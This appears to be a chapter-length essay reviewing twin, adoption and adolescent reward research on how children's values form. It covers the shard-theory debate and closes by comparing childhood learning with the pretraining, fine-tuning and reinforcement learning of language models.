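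Religion and politics are different, because the family matters when children are young. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that genes had little detectable influence on political attitudes before early adulthood, when twins began to leave home. Until then, upbringing accounted for much of the similarity between twins' attitudes. The table gives percentage estimates from several of these studies, including figures for religious values that Uzefovsky and colleagues take from a study that followed twins over time.

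| | Genes | Shared | Nonshared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prosocial behaviour, age 2 | 32 | 47 | 21 |
| Prosocial behaviour, age 7 | 61 | 3 | 36 |
| Concern for others' welfare, age 7 | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| Religious values, adolescence | 29 | 44 | 27 |
| Religious values, young adulthood | 41 | 37 | 22 |
| Religiousness while growing up, as men remembered it | 12 | 56 | 32 |
| The same men's religiousness at about 33 | 44 | 18 | 38 |

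A shared-environment estimate of 37 per cent in young adulthood is large, but some of it may come from twins influencing each other. Adoption studies avoid this problem. Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven political and religious attitudes they measured, parents had influenced their children through more than genes. The home had the most influence on general political orientation and belief in equality.

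Parents influence some attitudes more than others. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* tracked both attitudes from adolescence into adulthood. Parents passed on right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, respect for authority and convention) partly through the home, but their influence through the home on social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others) was negligible. Perhaps children hear more at home about obedience than about hierarchy between groups.

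### Harris, Plomin and the missing parents

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of psychology textbooks, thought that findings like these should end the belief that parents mould their children's characters. In a 1995 paper and in *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), she argued that most evidence for parents' influence has other explanations. Kind parents have kind children partly because they share genes, and parents are more affectionate towards children who are easy to love. Once researchers allow for genes, adults who grew up together are hardly more alike in personality than if they had grown up apart.

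Harris argued that lessons learned at home don't carry over to other settings because children learn separately how to behave in each one. Behaviour that makes a mother smile may be met with contempt in a playground. The children of immigrants may speak one language to their parents and another, without an accent, to everybody else. Harris thought that peer groups were mainly responsible for socialising children outside the home, but she accepted that parents affect how children behave at home and how they feel about their parents.

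The effect of shared environment on general kindness falls by the age of seven, which supports Harris. But Willoughby's adoptees still showed their parents' influence in their religion and politics after the age of 30. Almost anyone would count religion and politics as values, so Harris's conclusion can't extend to values in general, even if personality was her main concern.

Nonshared environment, the influences that make siblings differ apart from their genes, often accounts for the largest share of variation. If parents don't explain it, something else must, and Plomin has spent decades looking for the cause. To show that parental treatment contributes, researchers must find that parents treat siblings differently, that this goes with differences between the children, and that the link remains after accounting for genes. The simplest way to test all three is to compare identical twins.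 If the twin who gets more praise is also kinder, their genes can't explain the difference.

Such comparisons have found very little. Plomin reports that measured experiences typically account for 1 or 2 per cent of the differences in mental health and behaviour problems. In a study of 4,000 pairs of twins, parents' reports of the twins' environments from preschool to adolescence predicted only 0.2 per cent of the nonshared differences in behaviour problems at age 21. Plomin concludes that nonshared influences are real but largely unpredictable.

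He thinks much of the randomness may come from inside the body. Laboratory mice from an inbred strain are nearly identical genetically and live in standard cages, yet they differ a good deal in behaviour. The Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning, needs no parental care, so researchers can raise each one alone in an identical tank. The fish swam at different speeds on their first day, and those differences predicted their speeds ten weeks later. Tiny accidents in brain growth could cause similar differences among children.

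Plomin's evidence concerns psychological problems, and swimming speed is very different from fairness, so it isn't certain that the same holds for values. Reward learning could also produce unpredictable differences. Suppose identical twins each try sharing a biscuit with their brother. One happens to do it when he is in a good mood, and his smile raises her V for sharing, so she shares again and gets more smiles. Her sister tries it when he is in a bad mood and gives up. Researchers using twin data would count the resulting difference as part of E, just as they would a difference in how the girls' brains happened to grow.

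### What a small family share leaves out

Twin and adoption studies include few neglectful or violent families, because researchers rarely recruit them and adoption agencies turn many of them away. Mike Stoolmiller argued in 1999 that this could greatly reduce estimates of the shared environment's influence. Suppose differences between homes account for 20 of the 100 units of variance in a trait. If the homes in a study vary only half as much, measured by their standard deviation, they contribute a quarter as much variance, or 5 units out of 85. The estimated influence of homes then falls from 20 per cent to about 6. The objection is right in principle, but its importance depends on how narrow the range of homes is. Matt McGue and colleagues (2007) found that adoptive homes did vary less, but that correcting for this hardly changed their estimates for adolescents.

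Twin studies cannot detect an influence that is the same in every home or throughout a culture. Nearly all parents object when a toddler bites, so this lesson contributes nothing to C, even if no child would learn to stop without it. Children's sharing diverged across six societies in middle childhood, probably because they were learning from the people around them, but a twin study within any one of those societies would have missed this influence. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) comments on a proposal that heritability changes as culture does, and agrees that measuring culture more fully would help researchers understand genetic effects. If every school in a country began to teach sharing in the same way, children's experience would differ less, and the heritability of sharing could rise even though teaching mattered more than before.

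Plomin accepts much of this. He says that behavioural genetics describes "what is" and doesn't predict "what could be". The parent training trials are about what could be, because they introduced practices that families hadn't been using.

Children influence how people treat them, as Anderson, Lytton and Romney found when mothers dealt with other people's difficult sons. Suppose a girl has inherited a sunny temperament. When she shares, people thank her warmly, so she shares more. The same happens to her identical twin. In a twin study, all of this counts as a genetic effect, although the girls might not have kept sharing without the thanks. Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, notes that measures of parenting and other supposed environments are about 25 per cent heritable.

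In *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* (2006), genes largely explained why less prosocial children had more negative parents, while shared environment mainly explained the link between affectionate parents and prosocial children. So parents may be harsh partly in response to what a child is like, while warmth seems to be more a feature of the home. That leaves some room for parents to have an influence, though this measure of warmth can't show whether praise in particular accounts for the link.

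### Callousness in adopted children

Researchers have studied lack of kindness more closely than kindness itself. Callous-unemotional traits are a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others, and they predict serious antisocial behaviour. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* cites a review that put the heritability of these traits between 42 and 68 per cent.

In younger children, the family seems to matter more. Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, analysed teachers' ratings of 1,189 Swedish five-year-olds. Callousness ratings correlated at 0.72 for identical boys and 0.66 for fraternal boys, and the gap was similarly small for girls. Genes accounted for 25 per cent of the differences in callousness, shared environment for 48 and nonshared environment for 27. The large share for shared environment probably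 isn't just a result of teachers seeing twins as a unit, because when teachers rated the same children for impulsiveness, shared environment accounted for only 9 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero.

Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 American children whose adoptive parents had usually taken them home within days of birth. The biological mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed some of the adoptive mothers for three minutes as they got the children to tidy up, and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children for callousness.

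Adopted children were more callous if their biological mothers had been seriously antisocial, even though those mothers hadn't raised them, and less callous if their adoptive mothers praised them more. Praise also seemed to cancel the inherited risk. When adoptive mothers praised little, one standard deviation more antisocial behaviour in the biological mother was associated with 0.24 standard deviations more callousness in the child, compared with 0.01 when they praised a lot.

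This link between adoptive mothers' praise and children's callousness is better evidence than most research on parenting, because an adoptive mother can't have passed on genes that made her praise more and her child care more. The link also remained when the researchers allowed for how callous the children had been at 18 months, which matters because callous toddlers might have discouraged their mothers from praising them. The effects were modest. Taken separately, the biological mother's behaviour and the adoptive mother's praise each accounted for about 3 or 4 per cent of the differences between children.

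These results don't establish that reinforcement taught the children to care. Mothers who often say "good job" are probably warmer in general, and the researchers filmed them in only 334 of the families. The adoptive mothers who gave the praise also rated the children's callousness. In *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour*, Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in the same families. Biological mothers' fearlessness predicted fearlessness in their children, which in turn predicted callousness, and positive parenting weakened the connection. This helps explain what the children inherited, but it isn't an independent replication. In a separate sample of twins, callousness at age two predicted harsher parenting at three, but harsher parenting at two didn't predict callousness at three. Callousness also had no consistent connection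 with positive parenting.

*Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a much larger study by Kenneth Kendler and colleagues, who used Swedish records on 18,070 adoptees. Crime and related problems among biological relatives predicted whether an adoptee had a criminal conviction (an odds ratio of 1.5), but so did the same problems in the adoptive family (1.3 to 1.4). These results count against Eysenck's claim that adopted children hardly resemble their adoptive parents in this respect. Kendler's group found no sign that a good adoptive home helped children at high inherited risk more than it helped other children.

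### Does heritability refute shard theory?

In October 2022, a few weeks after Pope and Turner set out shard theory, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that behavioural genetics had already shown it to be wrong. He read it as a relatively "blank slate" theory, in which everyone inherits the same few crude reward circuits and everything else comes from experience. He argued that, if this were true, differences in values should come mostly from upbringing and culture, and genes should matter less as experience accumulates. He listed dozens of findings to the contrary. A 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million twin pairs found an average heritability of 49 per cent across thousands of traits. Political values were about 40 per cent heritable, and the heritability of kindness and intelligence rose during childhood. Some inherited differences appeared only at puberty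 or later. Brain scans also showed genetic influence throughout the cortex, whose local wiring Pope and Turner had assumed to be mostly random.

Miller also disputed the argument behind that assumption, which is that genes can't wire a feeling to a concept with no fixed place in the brain. He replied that genes that happen to build better motives can spread without any mechanism for locating the concept, just as genes that build a slightly better heart or spine do.

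Pope, who rejected the blank-slate label, guessed that genes explain about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He saw no reason why everyone should have the same reward circuits. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selection, so foxes must already have differed in what they found rewarding. He also didn't expect genes to matter less with age, since the reward system keeps working throughout life. Similarly, a new reinforcement learner acts at random, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function as it learns.

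Byrnes, whose work on the brain had influenced shard theory, gave a fuller version of this answer. He argued that if genes affect the innate reward function, people with similar reward functions will tend to end up living similar lives, but this takes time. He imagined Alice, whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing, growing up in a sheltered home where she never hears them. She can't become an authoritarian until she hears the arguments, which may not happen before adulthood. He admitted that he didn't know what kind of reward function would make those ideas appealing.

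Byrnes's explanation works well for heritability that rises with age, but his example is an awkward fit. The twin study of authoritarianism started from the hypothesis that genetic differences would grow between adolescence and adulthood, for much the same reason Byrnes gives. Differences between people did grow, but because of surroundings that twins share with each other and not with their other siblings. This is one trait in one study, and kindness in young children fits his explanation better.

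Pope and Byrnes also answered the point about brain scans. Pope said that "random" wiring can still follow a pattern set by genes, just as engineers can start a neural network from different kinds of random numbers. Byrnes said that the large-scale layout of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, and that only the details are learned. Byrnes also defended the argument about concepts, adding that some small children have no concept of death. Miller's comparison with the spine doesn't help him much, because a spine grows in the same place in everyone. Pope argued less convincingly that the genome, with about three billion letters, holds too little information to specify most of the brain. One reader pointed out that a short program can produce a very large and orderly result.

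Miller replied that calling all this "learning" hides what evolution has done. Genes need not specify every detail of development, because the environment supplies some of them through things every child will meet, such as gravity or other people. Lungs need air to grow properly, but nobody says they learn their shape from it. This is a fair warning about the word, and it would apply to an innate reward for smiles, which is useful only because babies have reliably had people around to smile at them.

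Miller was right that the original statement of shard theory barely covered differences between people. Heritability doesn't refute the theory, though, because genes that alter what a child finds rewarding also contribute to heritability in twin studies. But if shard theory is compatible with any heritability short of the extremes, as Pope's defence implies, the twin data can't support it either.

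Twin and adoption data can test at least one claim about external reinforcement, that ordinary differences in how parents reward and punish leave lasting differences in children's values. Shared environment accounts for only 3 per cent of the variation in kindness at seven, so differences between families in reward and punishment can explain little of it. Comparisons of identical twins suggest that uneven treatment within a family adds little to behaviour problems. Shared environment accounts for more of the variation in religion and politics, but this could be due to parents' example and conversation as easily as their praise. None of this shows that a child would learn to be kind if nobody ever responded to her kindness.

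Internal reward could contribute to all three shares. Inherited differences in what feels good would appear in A, differences between homes in how common certain rewards are would appear in C, and chance differences in the smiles each child receives would appear in E. To test Byrnes's suggestion, researchers would have to measure the reward function itself. They could measure how hard babies will work to make a stranger smile, check whether identical twins are more alike in this than fraternal twins, and test whether it predicts kindness at age seven.

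## Reward, peers and values in adolescence

A person's reward system changes with age, most obviously around puberty. If children's values depend on what they find rewarding, those values should shift in adolescence even if parents and teachers treat adolescents the same way they did before. Puberty may therefore roughly approximate an experiment researchers can't run, in which they would alter a child's reward circuits to see what happens to her values.

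Suppose the girl with the biscuit is now thirteen and finds her friends' laughter more rewarding than she used to. If reward shapes values, she should come to care more about being funny, or whatever else her friends enjoy. But her friends' presence might also make a tempting choice harder to resist without changing what she cares about. If her values have changed, the change should still influence her when she is alone a month later, not just while her friends are there.

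### The dual-systems model

Most research on reward in adolescence is about risk. The American psychologist Laurence Steinberg set out the best-known theory in *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-taking*. He proposed that changes in the brain's dopamine system around puberty make adolescents seek rewards more, especially when they are with friends. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people control themselves, matures more slowly. Adolescents are therefore most likely to be reckless in their mid-teens, when they want rewards badly and can't yet reliably hold back. B. J. Casey and her colleagues developed a similar account, which *Beyond Simple Models of Self-control to Circuit-based Accounts of Adolescent Behavior* later refined by looking at more specific brain circuits. *The Dual Systems Model* (2016) reviews the evidence and defends the original theory.

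The dual-systems model could be entirely right about teenage drivers even if their values don't change. On this model, a boy who drives too fast may still think that speeding is wrong, but his desire for the thrill is stronger than his ability to resist it.

Barbara Braams and colleagues (2015) tested the first half of the model by scanning people aged 8 to 27 in the Netherlands twice, two years apart, with usable scans from about 240 people each time. The volunteers guessed whether a computer would pick heads or tails, and won or lost coins. The nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that responds to reward, showed the largest difference in response between winning and losing at about 15 to 17. The volunteers also pumped up virtual balloons that earned money until they burst, and the number they burst also peaked in mid-adolescence. However, once the researchers allowed for age,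 people who burst more balloons did not have a stronger brain response.

That may be partly because the brain measure is noisy. Volunteers' responses in the first and second scans correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers also compared winning with losing, so the peak could reflect a weaker reaction to losses instead of a stronger one to wins.

Other studies disagree about whether there is a peak. Van Duijvenvoorde (2015) lists some that found a stronger response to reward in adolescents, some a weaker one and some little change. *A brief child-friendly reward task reliably activates the ventral striatum* reports that the response was weakest in mid-adolescence, though this depended on including the youngest and oldest participants. The role of hormones is also unclear. Braams and colleagues linked higher testosterone to a stronger response, but *Raging Hormones* cites a study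 that linked it to a weaker one, in a task where the reward had no bearing on the right answer.

### Risk in the laboratory and outside it

Natasha Duell and colleagues (2018) gave two risk-taking games and a questionnaire to 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Jordan, Kenya and Sweden. Risk-taking generally rose and then fell with age. Health risk-taking, such as getting drunk, peaked later than risk-taking in the games, and the age pattern for real-life risk-taking varied more between countries than the pattern for the games.

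Opportunity probably explains some of this, since few ten-year-olds can get hold of alcohol or a car. Ivy Defoe and colleagues (2015) combined laboratory studies, where everybody has the same opportunities, and found that adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children. A reward response that peaks in the mid-teens does not easily explain this result.

Some teenage risk-taking also doesn't look like a failure of self-control. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* points out that adolescents may go to great lengths to drink or have sex, and may not know the dangers. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* distinguishes seeking excitement from acting without thinking. Both peak in adolescence, but only acting without thinking is linked to poorer working memory.

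*An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, which followed well over a thousand young people from age 11 to 20, partly supports the dual-systems model. On a scale from 2 to 8, average sensation-seeking rose from 3.69 at age 11 to 4.40 at 15, then fell to 4.00 at 20. Delinquency also peaked at 15. But self-regulation dropped from 6.05 to 5.26 between 11 and 15 before partly recovering, whereas the model predicts slow improvement throughout.

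Newer research looks at connections between brain regions. *Longitudinal development of the anterior insula-nucleus accumbens white matter pathway through adolescence* (Borchers, Antonacci and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes in one such connection during adolescence predicted risk-taking in young adulthood. That would be a lasting effect on behavior, but not necessarily on values, because people could take more risks without approving of risk more.

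### Friends watching a driving game

Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, randomly assigned 306 people to play a driving game alone or with two people their own age in the room. The players were aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or 24 and over. They moved a car along a track as far as they dared, knowing that a wall might appear at any moment. In the youngest group, those with peers present took about twice as many risks as those who played alone. In the middle group they took about 50% more, and among the adults there was little difference. Because players were assigned at random, these differences can't be explained by how much time adolescents spend with friends.

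According to *The Teenage Brain*, a review of this research, the three age groups took about the same risks when alone. If adolescents had come to value risk more, they should have taken more risks than adults even when alone. But only about 50 people in each age group played alone, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

In *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking by Enhancing Activity in the Brain's Reward Circuitry*, Chein and colleagues (2011) looked for the cause in the brain. According to Temple University's *Study finds presence of peers heightens teen sensitivity to rewards* (2011), players in a scanner earned more money the faster they finished a driving route, and had to decide whether to stop at yellow lights. They played both alone and with friends watching from outside the scanner. Only the adolescents, aged 14 to 18, ran more lights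 when their friends watched. *Audience effects on the neural correlates of relational reasoning in adolescence* reports that their ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, which both respond to reward, also became more active. The study included only 14 adolescents, however.

Smith, Chein and Steinberg (2014), in *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking Even When the Probabilities of Negative Outcomes Are Known*, found that adolescents gambled more when a peer was watching, even when they knew the odds. So the effect doesn't depend on peers distracting them from working out the risks.

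Later experiments with other groups had mixed results. Defoe (2020) tested 327 Dutch adolescents, with an average age of nearly 14, on the yellow-light game. The presence of peers had no overall effect. However, boys took more risks than girls when peers were present, but not when they played alone. In *Explore with Me*, Lorenz and Kray (2022) had 184 people aged 8 to 18 play the balloon game and found that being watched made them take fewer risks but explore more.

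Powers and colleagues (2022) combined 53 reports on more than 5,000 participants and found that being watched increased adolescents' risk-taking by only 0.16 standard deviations on average. The effects varied widely. Their estimate of that variation implies that the true effect in most experiments lies within

0.16 ± 1.96 × √0.078

or between about −0.39 and 0.71. In some settings, then, company probably makes adolescents more careful. *Meta-analysis*, an essay on what such reviews can add to theory, quotes their finding that the effect was much greater when the peers favoured taking risks.

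That finding suggests that adolescents respond to what their friends want, not only to the excitement of company. *Combined Effects of Social Exclusion and Social Rank Feedback on Risky Decision-Making* describes an alternative theory, in which adolescents take calculated risks to win status. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* cites experiments in which the peer effect disappeared when a slightly older adult joined the group or when the player's mother was present. The status theory could explain the mother's effect, since a boy who drives recklessly to impress his friends has reason to stop when his mother is watching. But the reward account could explain it too, since her presence may make reckless driving less fun.

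### When friends approve of giving

If approval is especially rewarding to adolescents, friends should be able to make them kinder as well as more reckless. In *The influence of anonymous peers on prosocial behavior* (2016), Jorien van Hoorn and colleagues had adolescents divide tokens between themselves and a group while other young people appeared to give feedback online. The adolescents were more likely to give tokens to the group when the feedback favoured generosity, and gave less when it favoured selfishness.

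*Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword* (2022) shows more clearly how large such effects are. The researchers asked 146 adolescents to make a donation, showed them what another young person had given, and let them change the amount. They initially gave 2.7 units on average. They gave 0.95 units more after a fair example and 0.89 less after a selfish one. About half of those who could move towards the example did so. Older adolescents changed their donations less.

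In *Age differences in the prosocial influence effect*, Foulkes, Leung and colleagues (2018) asked 755 people aged 8 to 59 how likely they were to do various helpful things, told them a made-up average of other people's answers, and asked again. Children's and adolescents' answers moved towards the average, while adults' answers didn't reliably move. Children aged 8 to 11 moved more than adolescents aged 15 to 18. *Prosocial Influence and Opportunistic Conformity in Adolescents and Young Adults* also found that older participants were influenced less, in this case when giving real money to charity. Adults in earlier research had followed selfish examples more readily than generous ones, but this study found no sign of that in mid-adolescents.

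If peers influence adolescents because their approval has become unusually rewarding, the influence should be strongest in the mid-teens, but in these experiments it was already weakening by then. Participants also gave their second answers within minutes, so they may have adjusted to what seemed normal in the task without caring any more about charity.

### What a learning rate can show

A stronger response to reward might also change how fast adolescents learn. To test this, researchers have people choose repeatedly between options that give rewards at different rates. They use those choices to estimate the learning rate α, which is how much each new result changes what a person expects.

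Suppose the girl starts out expecting nothing from a red box, which then pays her 1 five times in a row and nothing the sixth time. If α is 0.2, she now expects 0.54 from it. If α is 0.8, she expects only 0.20, because the last result counts for so much. If she expects 0.4 from a blue box, the earlier choice rule gives her a 40 per cent chance of switching to blue when α is 0.2 and a 65 per cent chance when α is 0.8. Switching would therefore be some evidence for the higher α. A computer makes this calculation for every choice and finds the α that makes the whole series of choices most probable. It usually has to estimate how erratically she chooses as well, and the two can be hard to tell apart because fast learners and erratic choosers both switch a lot.

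Researchers have fitted such models to many groups of adolescents, with conflicting results. *Expecting the unexpected* (2023) reviews some studies in which adolescents had lower learning rates than adults, some in which rates fell with age, and some that found no difference. *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* (2025) tested the same people repeatedly and found that they learned more slowly from rewards as they got older, but how fast they learned from punishments didn't clearly change. In *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* (2026), German adolescents and adults had higher learning rates than children when rewards were stable, but not when rewards kept changing.

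Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley (2019) suggested that these results differ because the best learning rate depends on the task. A low rate works well if the red box's chance of giving a reward stays at four in five, because one failure then means little, but a high rate works well if the better box keeps changing. Older participants may be better at adjusting to the task, which would make learning rates seem to rise with age in one experiment and fall in another. Neil, Valton and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating a varying reward environment in childhood and adolescence*, therefore gave 121 people aged 8 to 16 both kinds of task. These tasks measure how adolescents learn about coloured boxes, so they can't show how quickly adolescents pick up their friends' values.

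Few of these experiments use approval as the reward. In one that does, Rebecca Jones and colleagues (2014) had 120 people aged 8 to 25 learn how often different peers would respond to them positively. Adolescents had lower learning rates for positive responses than children or adults, and distinguished less between friendlier and less friendly peers. They may have found approval more exciting without learning more from it.

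Younger adolescents may also follow their peers because they are less sure what they want. *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* (2021) reached this conclusion from people's choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, before and after they saw other people's preferences. In a simple model of this kind, a girl weighs her own opinion against a friend's. If her uncertainty about her own preference and her uncertainty about whether her friend's is a good guide both have a variance of 4, she should move 4/(4 + 4), or half, of the way towards her friend. If the first variance has fallen to 1 by the time she is eighteen, she should move only 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the way. In this model, influence falls with age without any change in how rewarding it is to agree.

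### Choosing friends or changing to match them

Outside the laboratory, friends may be alike because they influence each other or because similar people become friends. To separate the two, researchers ask everyone in a class or school year to name their friends and report their own behaviour, then ask again some months later. As *Early Adolescent Friendship Selection Based on Externalizing Behavior* explains, a statistical model can then estimate both effects together. If a boy starts drinking after his friends do, that is evidence of influence; if he already drinks and then befriends other drinkers, that is evidence of selection. Ivaniushina and Titkova (2021), in *Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior*, combined results from 26 articles that used this approach and found signs of both, although the result for one of the three measures of influence could have been due to chance.

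Matteo Giletta and colleagues (2021) combined 60 longitudinal studies of many kinds of behaviour. When two young people behaved alike at first, but one had friends who scored a standard deviation higher on the behaviour, that person later scored 0.08 standard deviations higher than the other on average. The effect did not vary with age, so the analysis does not support the idea that peer influence peaks in adolescence. The effect is also smaller than Harris's theory that peers socialise children would suggest, though small effects could add up over years.

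Sorjonen, Nilsonne and Melin (2023), in *Distorted meta-analytic findings on peer influence*, argue that even this effect could be an illusion caused by measurement error. Suppose nobody's drinking changes and friends have no influence, but questionnaires are imperfect, so that each person's scores on two occasions correlate 0.7. Suppose also that people choose similar friends, so that both scores correlate 0.3 with the friends' drinking. The standard analysis would then give an "influence" of

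(0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.10

The friends' drinking predicts the second score because it provides information about the person that the first score missed. Sorjonen and colleagues doubt that observational studies can prove that peers influence each other, though they don't deny that they do.

Experiments avoid this problem. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) combined 79 reports on more than 9,500 participants and found an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations. That is much larger than the effect that being watched has on risk-taking, perhaps because many of these experiments told adolescents what their peers thought or did. Greg Duncan and colleagues (2005) studied university roommates who had been assigned at random. Men who had drunk heavily at school drank more at university if their roommate had also been a heavy drinker.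 Because these men already drank heavily, the study is better evidence that peers can maintain a habit than that they can create one.

There is less evidence about kindness. *With a Little Help from Their Peers* cites a longitudinal study in which adolescents with kinder best friends were more likely to make being kind a goal, and this goal predicted how they behaved. The link was stronger in close friendships. A goal is closer to a value than a donation is, but people also choose friends who share their goals, so the link may not be due to friends' influence alone.

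### Do values follow reward?

Researchers usually measure adolescents' values by asking them how important different aims are. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes early adolescence and adolescence as the time when values change most. It cites a longitudinal study by Ella Daniel and Maya Benish-Weisman, in which Israeli adolescents came to care more about independence, excitement, achievement and power, and less about values focused on other people.

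This could happen because rewards become more attractive, but adolescents also have more freedom than children and compete more at school, and either could have the same effect. Studies of this kind also usually measure how important each value is compared with the others. A girl who starts to care much more about independence can therefore seem to care less about helping people, even if she cares about helping as much as before.

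A change in the average doesn't show how much individuals change. If every girl in a class came to value excitement slightly more, the average would rise, but the girl who valued it most would still value it most. Even adults' answers change. *Are values stable throughout adulthood* cites an Australian study in which answers given two years apart had correlations of 0.26 to 0.58, depending on the value. Some of that change is measurement error, so researchers need several measurements to tell whether a teenager's values have really changed.

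*Value incoherence precedes value change* offers an explanation of value change that doesn't depend on reward. In 13 longitudinal samples of children and adolescents from several cultures, it reports that those whose values conflicted were more likely to change them later. A boy might say, for example, that he most wants to help other people and also that he most wants to do better than them. If he gives up one of these aims because he notices the conflict, then thinking about his values has changed them. But he might instead have given it up because it brought him less reward than the other.

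People also don't always act on their values. According to *Values and value-related responses in early adolescence* (2026), whether they do depends on their circumstances, their opportunities and what else they want. A girl can value honesty and still lie to protect a friend. The studies of driving games and balloons measured what adolescents did, so they can't show whether adolescents' values have changed.

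The best evidence that reward affects adolescents is about what they do in the moment, and even that effect varies a good deal. There is much weaker evidence that a stronger response to reward changes their values. Braams and colleagues also asked their volunteers how persistently they pursued what they wanted. Those who reported more drive had a stronger brain response to winning, but average drive did not change with age, even though the brain response rose and fell. A questionnaire about drive doesn't measure values, but if a more responsive reward system reshaped what adolescents wanted, one might expect average drive to change too.

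Pope and Turner could reply that a value can outlast the rewards that formed it. If so, values that grew stronger as the reward response rose need not weaken when it falls. Researchers could test whether reward drives the change in values by measuring the reward response and values every year from age ten to twenty-five. If it does, adolescents whose response rises early should also change their values early, and the response should change first. The researchers would have to ask about values when no friends were around, and say in advance which values a stronger response should affect.

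## How childhood compares with the training of neural networks

Researchers can't alter a child's reward circuits to see how her values change, but developers choose what to reward when they train a language model, which is a neural network that produces text. Shard theorists think children and neural networks learn similarly enough that studying either can help explain the other. Pope (2023) writes in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that human value formation "is not that complex" and that its principles aren't very different from those behind current deep learning.

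### Why the analogy gave some researchers hope

On AXRP, Pope says that language models learn by the same mixture of prediction and reward that shard theory attributes to the brain, and concludes that this mixture is "the type of thing that you could get actual values out of". If it produces values in children, alignment researchers who use it have a chance of succeeding too.

Pope also favours copying the way children learn, because nobody can list everything that matters about human values. He would rather reproduce the process that creates them. You would face the same problem if you wanted to copy a painting but didn't know which features mattered. A photograph captures the colours better than another painter could, but the painter's copy will also have brushstrokes and smell of paint.

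Modeling the training of a neural network on childhood works only if developers know which parts of childhood shape values. If evolved social drives strongly shape children's values, a developer who copies learning from prediction and reward without those drives may have left out an essential part of the process.

Pope says the analogy can't rule out evil values, because "some humans are evil". Much of his optimism comes from using the models. He asked successive OpenAI models whether they should press a button that would make them hate humans, arguing that pressing it would seem a good idea to anyone who hated humans. The earliest model agreed if he put the question favourably. A later one refused without spotting the flaw in the argument, and GPT-4 explained the flaw. These were informal tests of models' answers, so they can't show how lasting or general the improvement was.

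### How developers train a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, a network with random weights reads a huge amount of human text and predicts each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Let p be the probability it gives to a word, and let x be 1 if that word comes next and 0 if it doesn't. Each word has a score, z, and a higher score means a higher p. Training changes the score roughly like this:

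z ← z + α(x − p)

The error, x − p, is the same one the girl used to learn how likely her brother was to smile. But in a network all the scores depend on the same weights, so correcting one prediction changes many others.

Pretraining most resembles the way children pick up language and expectations from the people around them, but it uses far more words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what children hear, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Children also learn by seeing and touching things and finding out what happens when they drop them.

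In the second stage, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used about 13,000 requests with answers that people had written. The model learns to predict those answers by the same rule as in the first stage. This resembles an adult showing a child how to do something, except that developers don't have to get the model's attention.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. Ouyang's group asked people to rank several answers to the same request, then trained a second network to score the answers in a way that predicted the rankings. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(2 − 1))), or 73 per cent. The language model then produces new answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This is something like praise. For mathematics and programming, a computer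 can check the answer instead, which is more like a puzzle box that either opens or stays shut. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised a pretrained model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent, without fine-tuning on examples first.

With r and V again standing for the reward received and the reward expected, a simple form of this training changes the answer's score by

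z ← z + α(r − V)(1 − p)

For an example written by a person, x is 1, so fine-tuning changes the score by α(1 − p). Reinforcement learning would make the same change if the model had produced the answer itself and received a reward 1 higher than expected. Najar and colleagues describe imitation in people in much the same way, using a "pseudo-reward".

Reinforcement and imitation still differ in what they can teach. If a model would give a certain answer once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning can't strengthen that answer until the model happens to produce it, while training on a single example makes it more likely immediately. Likewise, a child who has never thought of sharing can't earn praise for it, but she can learn it by watching her cousin.

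| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Reflexes, reward circuits and a brain layout shaped by evolution | Random weights in a layout chosen by engineers |
| Prediction | Sights, sounds and the results of her own actions | Mostly text that other people wrote |
| Imitation | She chooses whom to copy and has to work out the movements | Prediction of the text directly produces imitation |
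| Reward | Innate signals, and others she has learned to enjoy | Ratings and automatic checks |
| Who sets the reward | Mostly evolution | Developers |
| Timing | Everything at once, throughout life | Mostly in stages, after which the weights stay fixed |

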